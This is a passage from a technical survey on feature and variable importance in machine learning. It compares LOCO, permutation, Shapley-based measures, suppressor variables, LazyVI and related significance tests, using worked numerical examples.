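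Shuffling also breaks the link between the variable and the others, which can create inputs that never occur. Conditional permutation, which Strobl and co-authors proposed in 2008, instead draws a new value of Xj from cases in which the other variables have the same values. If we know that X2 = D, a new value of X1 is D plus a fresh signal S′. The network then outputs S′, so the importance of X1 is the average square of S − S′, which is 2. If we know X1 instead, D has a variance of 0.5. The old and new values of X2 are independent draws, so the importance of X2 is the variance of their difference, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

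Both are twice the LOCO importances. This is always true under squared error if the trained model is the best predictor. With the other variables fixed, the original prediction and the prediction with a redrawn Xj are independent draws from the same distribution. LOCO measures the variance of one draw, and conditional permutation measures the average squared difference between the two draws, which is twice that variance.

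#### Model reliance and population importance

Permutation importance describes a particular trained model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* credits Fisher and co-authors with naming this idea "model reliance". Population importance, such as the LOCO formula above, describes the best predictors, so it does not depend on which model a bank trained.

Suppose that Y, X1 and X2 are identical copies of one standard normal variable. A network that computes x1 and one that computes 3x1 − 2x2 both predict Y perfectly. The permutation importances of X1 and X2 are 2 and 0 for the first network, and 18 and 8 for the second. Both LOCO importances are 0 for either network, because each copy can replace the other. Each variable alone explains all of Y's variance, which is 1. An auditor who wants to know what happens if one data feed fails needs the permutation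 scores of the bank's own network, while an economist should ignore them.

Williamson and colleagues warn that a variable with great predictive value can look unimportant because it plays a small role in a given algorithm. Ewald and colleagues describe an example of the opposite error, in which a model computes x1 − x2 when X1 and X2 are identical and unrelated to Y. Its output is always 0, which is the best available guess. Shuffling X1 raises the error from 1 to 3, so X1 has a permutation importance of 2, even though it doesn't help predict Y either alone or together with X2.

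### Dividing up the explained variance

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, object that LOCO gives almost no importance to highly correlated variables, even if each predicts well alone. Their measure is the gain in predictiveness from adding a variable, averaged over all orders of adding the variables. It uses the Shapley formula from earlier, with the R² of the best predictor that uses only the variables in T as the payoff v(T). SHAP for one input bases the payoff on a model's output instead.

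In the two-variable example, the payoffs are 0 for no variables, 0.5 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for both. X1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 0.75. X2 adds 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The shares add up to 1, the total variance explained. When Y, X1 and X2 are identical, each variable gets 0.5.

This avoids giving zero to both copies of a feature. Williamson and Feng say that it solves the problem of correlated features, but the shares still depend on which columns the table includes. If we add a second copy of X2 to the two-variable example, the population stays the same, but X1's share rises from 0.75 to about 0.83, and the two copies of X2 get about 0.08 each.

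SAGE, which Covert and co-authors introduced in 2020, applies Shapley values to the error of one trained model. The payoff is how much the error falls when the model is given the variables in T. Like SHAP, SAGE needs a rule for filling in absent variables, and in theory it draws them from their distribution given the present ones. If the model is the best predictor, this again gives 0.75 and 0.25. But *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that exact conditional sampling is intractable and that analysts typically permute the values instead.

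Permuting changes the answer. With only X1 present, the model's average output is X1, which differs from Y by D, so the error is 1 and the payoff is 0. With only X2 present, the average output is −X2, the error is 2 and the payoff is −1. X2 therefore adds −1 if it comes first and +1 if it comes second. Its average contribution is 0, and X1's is 1.

The zero is not a reliable sign of X2's importance, though it looks right for a variable unrelated to Y. For a linear model fitted by least squares, this version of SAGE equals the variable's coefficient times its covariance with the outcome. If X2 carried a little of the signal, so that X2 = D + 0.2S, the model would have to compute 1.25(x1 − x2), and X2 would score −1.25 × 0.2 = −0.25, a negative importance for a variable that is both informative and necessary. Wilming and colleagues similarly report a Shapley value of zero for a suppressor when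 R² is the payoff, but only when they reuse one model's coefficients for every set of variables. When they fit a separate model to each set, the suppressor's score is not zero.

| Measure | What it describes | Treatment of the other variable | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | Best predictor | Ignored | 0.5 | 0 |
| Covariance with the output (Pattern) | Trained network | Ignored | 1 | 0 |
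| Coefficient | Trained network | Held fixed | 1 | −1 |
| LOCO, total Sobol index | Best predictors | Known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation | Trained network | Known, but link broken | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | Trained network | Known, link kept | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley shares of R² | Best predictors | Average over all orders | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| SAGE with permuted values | Trained network | Average over all orders, link broken | 1 | 0 |

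### Whether a suppressor is important

X1 scores above zero in every row, so the dispute is about X2. X2 is a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the outcome on its own but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Suppressors are common. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of age, which a model may need to adjust blood pressure readings even if the disease it predicts is unrelated to age. Lighting or weather can play the same role in photographs.

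Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* how a suppressor's score can mislead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. If the test shows 140 and the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is over 99%, because the expected reading without diabetes is only about 97. If the patient ate 110 grams, the expected reading without diabetes is about 129, and the probability falls below 1%. The large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so large amounts of carbohydrate get negative Shapley values. Someone who saw only these values might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

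Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give a variable a non-zero score only if the variable is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. They are concerned about how people use the scores. For example, a doctor who sees that a model gives weight to age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or may know that it isn't one and reject a sound model.

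They also point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove that attribute's influence from another variable. In the two-variable example, the network's output, S, is independent of X2 only because the network subtracts x2. If we delete X2 and refit the model, the best prediction is X1/2, which has a correlation of 0.71 with X2. A regulator who saw a large score for X2 and ordered the bank to drop it would make the model's predictions more correlated with X2.

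Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead describe variable selection as a search for the smallest set of predictive variables, meaning those that add information about the outcome when all the others are known. X2 belongs in that set. This definition is sensible for people who must decide what to measure, like the hospital administrators Williamson and Feng mention. If X1 is a disease marker and X2 is the patient characteristic that shifts it, leaving X2 unrecorded loses half of the explained variance, so a score of zero for X2 would mislead the administrators.

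The disagreement is only over whether "X2 is important" should imply that X2 is related to the outcome, or that we would predict worse without it. People tend to assume the former, so Haufe and colleagues are right that an unexplained score for a suppressor is likely to mislead. But importance can't in general require a variable to be associated with the outcome on its own. Under that requirement, both coins in the earlier example would score zero, although nothing else affects the outcome. Martin and Haufe themselves argue that looking at one variable at a time is not enough, because two variables can together carry information that neither carries alone.

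### How attribution methods treat suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* tested attribution methods on 100 synthetic datasets of 1,000 images each. Every image had 64 pixels and belonged to one of two classes. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so a linear classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one.

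Permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation gave significant scores to the upper right corner when the scores were averaged over images. Permutation importance and relevance propagation scored it much higher than the lower left corner, which contained signal without the distractor. One test measured how often a pixel related to the class outscored an unrelated one, where 50% is chance. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 60%, while Pattern and FIRM came close to 100% when the signal was strong.

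Wilming and colleagues then derived exact formulas for a two-variable problem with a yes-or-no outcome. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the two features' noise was correlated, while Pattern and FIRM gave it zero. Ignoring low scores would not fix the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

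These results show that a high score from most standard methods is no evidence that a feature is related to the outcome. They don't settle which premise is right, because the tests take association with the outcome as the correct answer. Pattern does well because it measures covariance, and methods that describe what the network computes are bound to fail.

*EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, reports the same weakness on images of simple block shapes, where smoothing the background noise turns pixels near a shape into suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to handle suppressors in nonlinear models. It first fits a local linear model around one input, as LIME does, then uses real training cases near that input to measure how each feature varies with the local model's output.

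They illustrate it with three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and a label that depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The ideal classifier computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). At s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so x3 appears as important as x1. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0). However, each feature on its own is independent of the label, so a strict association rule would set all three scores to zero. PatternLocal is more useful here because it doesn't follow that rule.

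On the block-shape images, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on both nonlinear tasks. But when shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. It also needs training cases similar to the input and images that line up with each other, as medical scans often do.

Suppression may not be the main problem in larger image networks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the training images, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks in the first condition relied on the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of classification performance, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the class.

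Five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark area's relative score, while the watermark's relationship to the class during training explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even in heatmaps from networks trained without watermarks. The scores therefore depended much more on how visually striking the watermark was than on its value for prediction or noise removal.

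This also weakens the best-known success of relevance propagation, the discovery that a model recognised horses by a copyright tag. Clark and colleagues used the original study's propagation settings, and the heatmap highlighted the tag whether or not the network had learned to use it. Such a heatmap can still suggest where to look, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the tag.

### What would make an explanation correct

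Haufe and colleagues argue that these problems arise because researchers often design an algorithm first and then look for uses for it, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance. They propose that researchers start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method. They recommend analysing the method mathematically and testing it on data with known answers before improving other qualities such as robustness.

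A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features the model could do without. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. The developer's question is about the model, but answering the other two also requires knowing how the data were generated.

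They also criticise tests that remove a feature and check whether performance falls. Removing X2 always makes predictions worse, so a method that gives X2 a high score looks faithful. The ROAR benchmark, which deletes high-scoring pixels and retrains, is in effect LOCO for groups of pixels. It is a reasonable test of what the best predictor needs, but it identifies features associated with the outcome poorly.

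Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley is an attempt to keep information from combinations of variables without giving scores to suppressors. Ordinary conditional Shapley values measure what a variable adds when we have observed the others, while cc-Shapley measures what it adds when we have set the others by intervention. Glucose is a collider, a variable affected by two others, in this case diabetes and breakfast. Observing a collider creates an association between its causes, because one can explain away the other, but setting it by intervention does not. Breakfast therefore scores zero, and glucose is credited with the improvement that comes from knowing what the patient ate.

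We can calculate these scores for the two-variable example if X2 is a patient characteristic that raises the marker X1. At (3, 1), the conditional Shapley values were 1.75 and 0.25. With this method, x1 adds 1.5 alone and 2 when we set x2, so it still scores 1.75, but x2 now scores 0. The scores therefore no longer add up to the output of 2. The method does credit both coins in the earlier example, because each is a cause of the outcome.

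In a more realistic synthetic model of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley correctly associated it with higher risk. In real measurements of proteins in cells, one protein alone had a slight positive association with the target. cc-Shapley preserved this association, while the ordinary values were mixed or negative. But cc-Shapley needs a causal diagram of the variables, which usually requires expert knowledge. It also needs two fitted models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other variables. It is unsuitable for raw images because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next.

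### Readings that the scores do not support

The most serious mistake is to treat importance as a causal effect. X1 has a positive importance on every measure above, but changing X1 would not change Y, because Y is one of the causes of X1. Haufe and colleagues give the medical example of a symptom that predicts a genetic condition very well, although treating the symptom does not cure the condition. We can't tell a cause from an effect by its importance score, even if the model is perfect and the sample is unlimited. Similarly, loan applicants may be advised to make a change that improves the bank's estimate but not their ability to repay.

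A score of zero is also easy to misread. A LOCO importance of zero may only mean that another variable carries the same information, as with the identical copies. A variable that explains no variance alone can still be one that the best predictor needs. A permutation importance of zero may mean that this particular model ignored a useful variable.

| Measure | What a non-zero score means | What it does not imply |
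|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | The average outcome differs with the variable's value | The best predictor needs the variable |
| Coefficient | The prediction changes if only this variable changes | The real outcome would change too |
| LOCO | The best prediction is worse without the variable | The variable is informative on its own |
| Permutation | Scrambling the variable changes this model's error | The variable has any relation to the outcome |
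| Conditional permutation | Scrambling what the others don't reveal about the variable changes this model's error | Another model would rely on it as much |
| Shapley shares of R² | The variable improves the best prediction from at least one set of the others | The share would survive a change in the list of variables |

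## Estimating variable importance with deep networks

A well-trained network can approximate the best possible predictor, which nobody can compute for real data. Statisticians therefore use networks to estimate population importance, usually in the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) form. This requires approximating both the best predictor that uses a given variable and the best predictor that omits it, and the latter takes more computation.

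### One training run per variable

If a network takes an hour to train and there are 100 variables, LOCO takes 101 hours. A faster alternative is to train once, replace a variable with its average in every case, and measure how much the error rises. Papers on this topic call this "dropout", but that usually means switching off random neurons during training, so "blanking" is clearer.

Blanking a variable gives a biased estimate of its importance because the network's weights were trained with that variable present. In the two-variable example, the network computes x1 − x2. With x2 set to 0 it predicts x1, although the best prediction from X1 alone is x1/2. The error is 1 instead of 0.5, which doubles the estimated importance of X2. Blanking X1 gives an estimate of 2 instead of the correct 1.

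Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, derive the size of this bias for linear models. Blanking a variable with coefficient β gives an importance of β² times the variable's variance, whereas its true importance is β² times the variance that remains once the other variables are known. In a model with two variables whose correlation is 0.9, blanking overstates the importance of each more than fivefold.

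### Intervals that fail at zero

An estimate of importance is of little use without a confidence interval. Small errors in the network have a limited effect on the estimate, because the best predictor has the lowest possible squared error and a small departure from it raises that error only by the square of the departure. If a network's predictions typically differ from the best predictor's by 0.1, its squared error is higher by about 0.01. If the departure shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of cases n grows, its effect on the importance shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error.

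Williamson and colleagues built their general framework on this fact. Under their conditions the estimate is approximately normal and efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. If ε is the best predictor's error with all the variables and ε₋ⱼ its error without Xj, the standard error is

SE = √( Var(ε₋ⱼ² − ε²) / n )

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

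The formula breaks down when the variable has no importance. The best predictors with and without it are then the same function, so ε₋ⱼ equals ε in every case and the variance is zero. This leaves only the difference between two imperfect networks, which may not be normally distributed or centred on zero. In *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) simulated 100 datasets of 5,000 cases at each of several correlations between two variables. Their intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time, except when the two variables were identical. The true importance was then zero, and coverage dropped sharply. This is a problem because people often want to know whether a variable matters at all.

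The remedy is sample splitting, which measures the two networks' errors on separate sets of cases. The noise in the two errors then no longer cancels, so the standard error stays positive even at zero importance. This makes the test valid, but it can also make the standard error much larger, so the test misses many weak variables. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the variable's true importance is 0.05, everything is normally distributed, and 5,000 cases are available for evaluation. If both networks use all the cases, the standard error is about 0.006 and the effect is obvious. If each network gets half of them, the standard error is about 0.041, and a typical interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13.

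### LazyVI, a correction instead of a refit

Splitting doesn't reduce the number of training runs. Gao and colleagues' method, LazyVI, does. It starts from the trained network and looks for a small change to its weights that makes up for the missing variable. For small changes, the output moves by approximately the change in each weight times the gradient with respect to that weight. Finding the right change is therefore a linear regression:

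1. Train the network once on all the variables, and record its error on held-out cases.
2. Replace variable j with its average in every training case.
3. Run the trained network on these blanked inputs and compute the remaining error, e_i, for each case i.
4. Compute g_i, the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, at each blanked input.
5. Regress the errors on the gradients with a ridge penalty, which discourages large changes. That is, find the Δ that minimises (1/n) Σ (e_i − Δ·g_i)² + λ‖Δ‖².
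6. Add Δ to the trained weights, run the corrected network on blanked held-out cases, and subtract the error from step 1.

Cross-validation chooses the penalty λ. As λ grows, the correction shrinks towards nothing and LazyVI turns back into blanking.

In the small network, blanking X2 leaves a prediction of x1 and an error of S − (S + D) = −D. The best linear fit to −D is −x1/2, so the corrected prediction should be x1/2. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, the regression splits this correction equally between the weight into the active neuron and the weight out of it, and each shrinks from 1 to 0.75 in size. But the network multiplies the two weights, so the slope becomes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 instead of 0.5. The estimated importance of X2 is then about 0.51, while the true value is 0.5 and blanking without the correction gives 1. For X1, the estimate is about 1.06 and the true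 value is 1.

The small leftover error comes from treating the network as linear in its weights. Gao and colleagues rely on a result showing that this error disappears in very wide networks. They prove that with enough width and a large enough penalty, LazyVI's total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their theorem also assumes that the output varies smoothly with the weights, although their experiments use ReLU networks.

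In a simulation with four variables and 1,000 cases, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the search for λ, while retraining took 7.5 seconds. Both methods had little bias, and their intervals had the right coverage. In another simulation, coverage for the important variables improved as the network got wider, but it was poor for the unimportant ones, as expected from the problem at zero.

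Gao and colleagues also predicted winter rainfall in the southwestern United States from ten measures of ocean temperature, using simulated climate records. Several of the measures, taken in overlapping parts of the Pacific, were nearly interchangeable. Blanking greatly overestimated the importance of two of them, while LazyVI's estimates were close to those from retraining.

### Warm starts

Sun and Raskutti replace the regression with ordinary training. They blank the variable, start from the trained weights instead of random ones, and continue gradient descent until the validation error stops falling.

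We can follow this in the two-variable example by treating the slope on x1 as a single weight. The slope starts at 1, and its best value is 0.5. If each training step covers half the remaining distance, the slope goes to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the estimated importance of X2 falls from 1 to about 0.63, 0.53 and 0.51, so stopping too early overstates the importance. Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, since both leave the weights somewhere between those of the trained network and those of the refitted one.

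With 100 variables and 5,000 cases, warm starts were about as accurate as LazyVI and much faster. LazyVI repeats its regression for many values of λ, which becomes slow as the sample grows. Warm starts also work for any model trained by gradient steps, including boosted decision trees. Warm starts can speed up the calculation of Shapley shares, which needs a reduced model for many sets of variables. In that calculation, they were two to three times faster than retraining.

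The Shapley shares were useful in a study that used 7,384 hourly records from nine sensors to examine nitrogen oxide emissions from a Turkish gas turbine. The sensor readings were so correlated that every LOCO importance was low, but the Shapley share of the temperature at the turbine inlet stood out.

The supporting theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. Sun and Raskutti's theorem on intervals applies to ReLU networks without biases, on inputs scaled to the same length. Yet it also assumes that the activation function's slope changes smoothly, a condition ReLU fails because its slope jumps at zero.

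### Yes-or-no outcomes

Singh, Pennella and colleagues extended LazyVI to binary outcomes, such as default or repayment, in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (July 2026). They replaced the ridge regression in step 5 with a penalised logistic regression and measured importance by the drop in log-likelihood.

The simulations tested LazyVI on ten variables, nine of which affected the outcome. In the nonlinear version, LazyVI detected each of the nine in at least 96% of simulations. Ordinary logistic regression detected three of them less than 5% of the time, because their effects were symmetric around zero. LazyVI wrongly flagged the tenth variable in 4.7% of nonlinear simulations and 5.9% of linear ones, close to the intended 5%. Compared with an existing testing package for networks, LazyVI took about a quarter of the time in the linear version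 and a fifth in the nonlinear one.

Singh and colleagues also point out that Gao and colleagues' original bound allows an approximation error as large as the sampling error, so it is too weak to justify the intervals. The 2026 paper proves a tighter bound, but only if the number of weights grows more slowly than √n/log n. For 5,000 cases that expression is about 8, and the simulated networks had about 3,000 weights. The condition concerns growth rates, so it sets no exact limit, but the networks tested hardly fit it. It also restricts network size, whereas the earlier theory needs wide networks.

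Another problem is that the paper derives a normal distribution for its test statistic when the variable has zero importance, even though the variance in that formula is then zero, for the reason given above. The 4.7% and 5.9% are encouraging, but results from two simulated settings are not a guarantee.

On images of handwritten 8s and 9s, the researchers blanked whole regions. For the bottom half of the image, retraining gave an importance of 0.075, LazyVI 0.129 and blanking 1.050. For a small region where the lower loop of the 8 closes, LazyVI was within 7% of retraining, while blanking was four times too high. (The paper gives two incompatible results for the top half, one significant and one not.)

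LazyVI's reported speed on these images is misleading. Its final fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but the 4.5 seconds exclude 30 earlier fits used to choose the penalty. If each of those took as long as the final fit, LazyVI would need more than two minutes per region and retraining would be faster.

### Tests that avoid the problem at zero

The generalised covariance measure instead averages the product of two errors, one from predicting Xj from the other variables and one from predicting Y from those same variables. If Xj adds no information about Y beyond the other variables, the average is zero. In the two-variable example, both errors for X1 are S, so the measure is 1. For X2, the errors are (D − S)/2 and (S − D)/2, so the measure is −0.5.

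The product of the errors still varies from case to case when the true value is zero. The usual normal test therefore works at zero, provided both predictions are accurate enough.

Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compare the precision of the covariance measure and LOCO, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. In a linear model, the covariance measure is always more precise, and for weak variables LOCO needs almost four times as many cases to match it. Much of this difference arises because LOCO grows with the square of the coefficient, and squaring a number doubles its relative error.

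However, the covariance measure can entirely miss important variables. If Y = X² plus noise and X is symmetric around zero, the measure is zero although X determines everything predictable about Y. It is also zero for both coins in the earlier example, where the outcome depends on whether exactly one shows heads. LOCO detects the variables' importance in both cases. The covariance measure also needs 2p models for p variables, compared with p + 1 for LOCO. It did better than LOCO in most of Zheng and Raskutti's simulations, but neither method reliably found variables that mattered only through an interaction.

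#### Testing one trained network

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) tests a variable's importance in a single model, without refitting it. The method masks the variable with a baseline value, such as its average, and records for each test case whether the true value gives a better prediction than the masked one. If the variable doesn't help, the true value should do better no more often than a fair coin lands heads. With 100 test cases and a 5% error rate, 59 or more improvements count as significant. The test also counts exactly 58 as significant with a probability of about a quarter, which makes the error rate exactly 5% for a variable whose median effect is zero.

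This guarantee requires no large-sample approximation and almost no assumptions about the model. But it applies to the median improvement of one trained network, so AICO measures model reliance. It can also miss a variable that helps greatly in 10% of cases and doesn't help in the rest, because the median ignores how large the improvements are.

The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for attribution. If we mask only the variable being tested, both variables in the two-variable example are significant, with median improvements of about 0.91 and 0.45. Giesecke and colleagues offer another version that masks all the other variables too, and recommend it as robust to correlation. It achieves this robustness by ignoring the variables' combined effects. In the same example, X1's median improvement is then exactly 0 and X2's is negative, so the test would find neither variable important,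 although together they predict Y perfectly.

An older test by Horel and Giesecke (2020) averages the squared partial derivative of the trained network with respect to a variable. The test gives both variables a score of 1, and its guarantee holds only in large samples. Conditional permutation can also test whether a variable's real values fit the outcome better than redrawn ones. This test is exact if the analyst knows the variable's distribution given the other variables, which is rare outside simulations.

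| Method | Networks trained for p variables | X1 | X2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | p + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Intervals away from zero, or anywhere with split samples |
| Blanking | 1 | 2 | 1 | None for population importance |
| LazyVI, tiny penalty | 1, plus p regressions | 1.06 | 0.51 | Intervals away from zero, under restrictive conditions |
| Generalised covariance | 2p | 1 | −0.5 | Test valid at zero |
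| Average squared derivative | 1 | 1 | 1 | Large-sample test |
| AICO, only the tested variable masked | 1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | Exact test of one network |

Giesecke and colleagues compared several of these tests on 19 simulated variables, 7 of them irrelevant, over ten training runs. Out of 70 possible false detections at the 5% level, AICO made none, LOCO made 2 and conditional permutation made 11. All three found every relevant variable in every run. The relevant variables were easy to find with a million training cases and half a million test cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about power in small samples. AICO's advantage is that it requires several orders of magnitude less computation than the alternatives, according to the paper.

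AICO was also applied to credit card default, where gender, marital status and age were significant even after allowing for past payments. The models therefore predicted default better with those variables, but any of them could still be unrelated to default on its own, since AICO would also find a suppressor significant.

### Testing thousands of variables

Singh and colleagues tested 15,837 genes for a link to cognitive decline in 521 people. At a 5% error rate, about 790 genes would pass by chance even if none mattered. They rank the genes by p-value and list the top ten, none of which appears in the top ten from logistic regression. Earlier biological studies make a few of the genes plausible, but we can't tell from the list how many are false positives.

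Analysts in this position usually try to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the variables they select. Knockoffs do this by adding a synthetic copy of every variable. The copies have the same correlations with the other variables as the originals, but the analyst constructs them without looking at the outcome. An irrelevant variable is as likely to score below its copy as above it. So if 50 variables score above their copies by some margin and 5 score below their copies by the same margin, about 5 of the 50 are probably false findings.

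Knockoffs work with scores from almost any network, but the copies have to be accurate. Constructing them requires modeling how all the variables vary together, which can be as hard as the original prediction problem. In Giesecke and colleagues' comparison, where many of the variables were not normally distributed, knockoffs that assumed a normal distribution selected irrelevant variables 21 times out of 70. Copies generated by a neural network reduced this to 8, but also missed relevant variables 5 times out of 120.

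Other researchers build variable selection into the network. One method penalises all the weights leaving an input as a group, so that they reach zero together and the variable drops out. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* instead adds fake variables, removes the least important inputs in stages, and uses the number of fake variables that remain to estimate how many of the remaining real variables were selected wrongly. If two variables carry the same information, either method may keep one and discard the other only because of the network's random starting weights.

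RATE, a Bayesian method, ranks variables without testing them, so its rankings have no error rate. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, which implies a distribution over a linear coefficient for each variable. RATE measures how much the distribution of the other coefficients would change if we learned that one of them was zero, then scales the scores to add up to 1. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* applied it to deep networks. If the coefficients are independent, learning that one is zero doesn't change the distribution of the others, so a variable can have a large effect and still contribute nothing to the ranking.

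### Regions chosen by a saliency map

A radiologist may want a p-value for the part of a scan that a saliency map highlights. An ordinary test is invalid because the same image determines which region is tested. Among 100 independent regions of pure noise, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is over 99%, and a map that highlights the most striking region is likely to select one of these.

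Selective inference corrects for the choice by computing the p-value only over images in which the map would have chosen the same region. Suppose there are two regions, each with a brightness drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the map picks the brighter. Their values are 2.0 and 1.5. An ordinary test gives the first region a p-value of 0.023. But the map would have chosen it only if its value exceeded 1.5, and given that, the chance of a value above 2.0 is 0.023/0.067, or about 0.34, so the result is no longer significant.

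For a real network, the hard part is finding all the images for which the map would select the same region. This is feasible for ReLU networks because their output is piecewise linear as the image changes along a straight line, so a computer can find the stretches of the line where the selected region stays the same. The calculation also needs a model of the noise in the image. The p-value concerns the pixels in the region and doesn't show that the network relied on them.

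Choosing the regions before seeing any scores avoids the problem. Singh and colleagues did this with the digits, dividing every image into a fixed grid of 16 squares and multiplying each p-value by 16.

### Small networks, and networks that learn features

Nearly all the evidence for these shortcuts comes from small problems. LazyVI and warm starts have mostly been tried on fully connected networks with one to three layers, between 4 and a few hundred variables, and at most some thousands of cases. The main exception is a convolutional network for handwritten digits. Gao and colleagues found that retraining it for a single step from the trained weights nearly matched a full refit with a fifth of the computation, but they have no theory for that result. Singh and colleagues leave convolutional networks and transformers to future work, and note that LazyVI's matrix has a row and a column for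 every case. For the 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, the matrix would have 250 billion entries. AICO scales better because it only requires running the model, and its developers have applied it to a large sequence model of mortgage borrowers.

Width alone doesn't make the linear approximation accurate. If we split each hidden neuron of the small network into 100 weaker copies, LazyVI's corrected slope would still be 0.5625 instead of 0.5. The approximation improves when the weights are large compared with the change required. For example, if the network computed h1 as 11h1 − 10h1, and h2 in the same way, the slope would be about 0.5001. Wide-network theory describes networks like this, which start with large random weights that mostly cancel and barely move during training. The weights of networks that learn their own features change substantially, so the theory doesn't describe their training.

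This objection to LazyVI is weaker than it first appears, because LazyVI makes its approximation around the trained weights, so the correction can use the features the network has already learned. In Gao and colleagues' tests, starting from random weights gave much worse estimates.

The method can still fail when prediction without the variable requires a feature that the network never learned. Suppose X1 and X2 are identical, Y is the absolute value of X1, and the network uses only x1. The true LOCO importance of X1 is zero, since X2 can replace it. But once we blank x1, the gradients are at most linear in x2, and no linear function of x2 helps to predict its absolute value. LazyVI would attribute all of Y's variance to X1. A warm start begins with the same gradients, so the stopping rule could end training before the network learned to use x2. Only a refit from new starting weights would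 reliably show that X1 is redundant.

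## Which assumptions of variable importance hold for deep networks

Statisticians developed variable importance for tables with columns such as debt and income. Deep networks often take photographs or text as input instead, and retraining one from different starting weights can change which inputs it relies on. An importance score may therefore mean less for a network than for a regression.

### The case for carrying the notions over

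Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, complains that popular explanation methods are algorithms whose target nobody has defined, so nobody can say whether their output is correct. The proposed remedy is to define an explanation as an importance measure, such as the average change in some summary of the model when we perturb a variable:

I_f(X_j) = E[ d( s_f(X_j), s_f(X̃_j) ) ]

Here X̃_j is the perturbed variable, s_f is the summary and d measures the difference. Permutation importance is the case where the summary is squared error, the perturbation is a shuffle and d is the increase in that error.

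A sample average can estimate such a quantity, and under mild conditions the estimate approaches the true value as the number of cases grows. The bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gives a confidence interval. Researchers can also test a method on simulated data with a known answer instead of asking people whether a heatmap looks right. Ghidini concedes that a correct estimate may still be useless to its recipient, and sets aside uncertainty about the model as a problem to address before explaining it.

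An estimate can also converge to a number that is irrelevant to any question people ask. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore requires an explanation to have an interpretation, meaning a clear link to such a question. The paper defines an explanation as a statistic of a function, a rule that reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, just as an average summarises a dataset. SHAP and LIME are statistics in this sense, and so is layer-wise relevance propagation if the rule may also use the network's weights. The error rate is one too, so being a statistic isn't enough to make a method useful. Even when a statistic has a clear interpretation, people can misread it. For example, many people take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme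 as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

Attribution methods are all meant to show which features matter, but they give different answers, so they can't all express the same idea. Bordt and colleagues think that most of them lack an interpretation, but each could still express a different, clear idea. For example, the gradient measures sensitivity, integrated gradients measures contribution relative to a baseline, and LOCO (leave one covariate out) measures how much worse the best prediction gets without a variable.

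How useful that reading is depends on the data. People who use importance scores usually assume that a variable means the same thing in every case, that removing it leaves the inputs realistic, that the data determine its score, and that an average over cases describes each case.

### Does a variable mean the same thing in every case?

A debt column contains a debt for every applicant, but a pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next.

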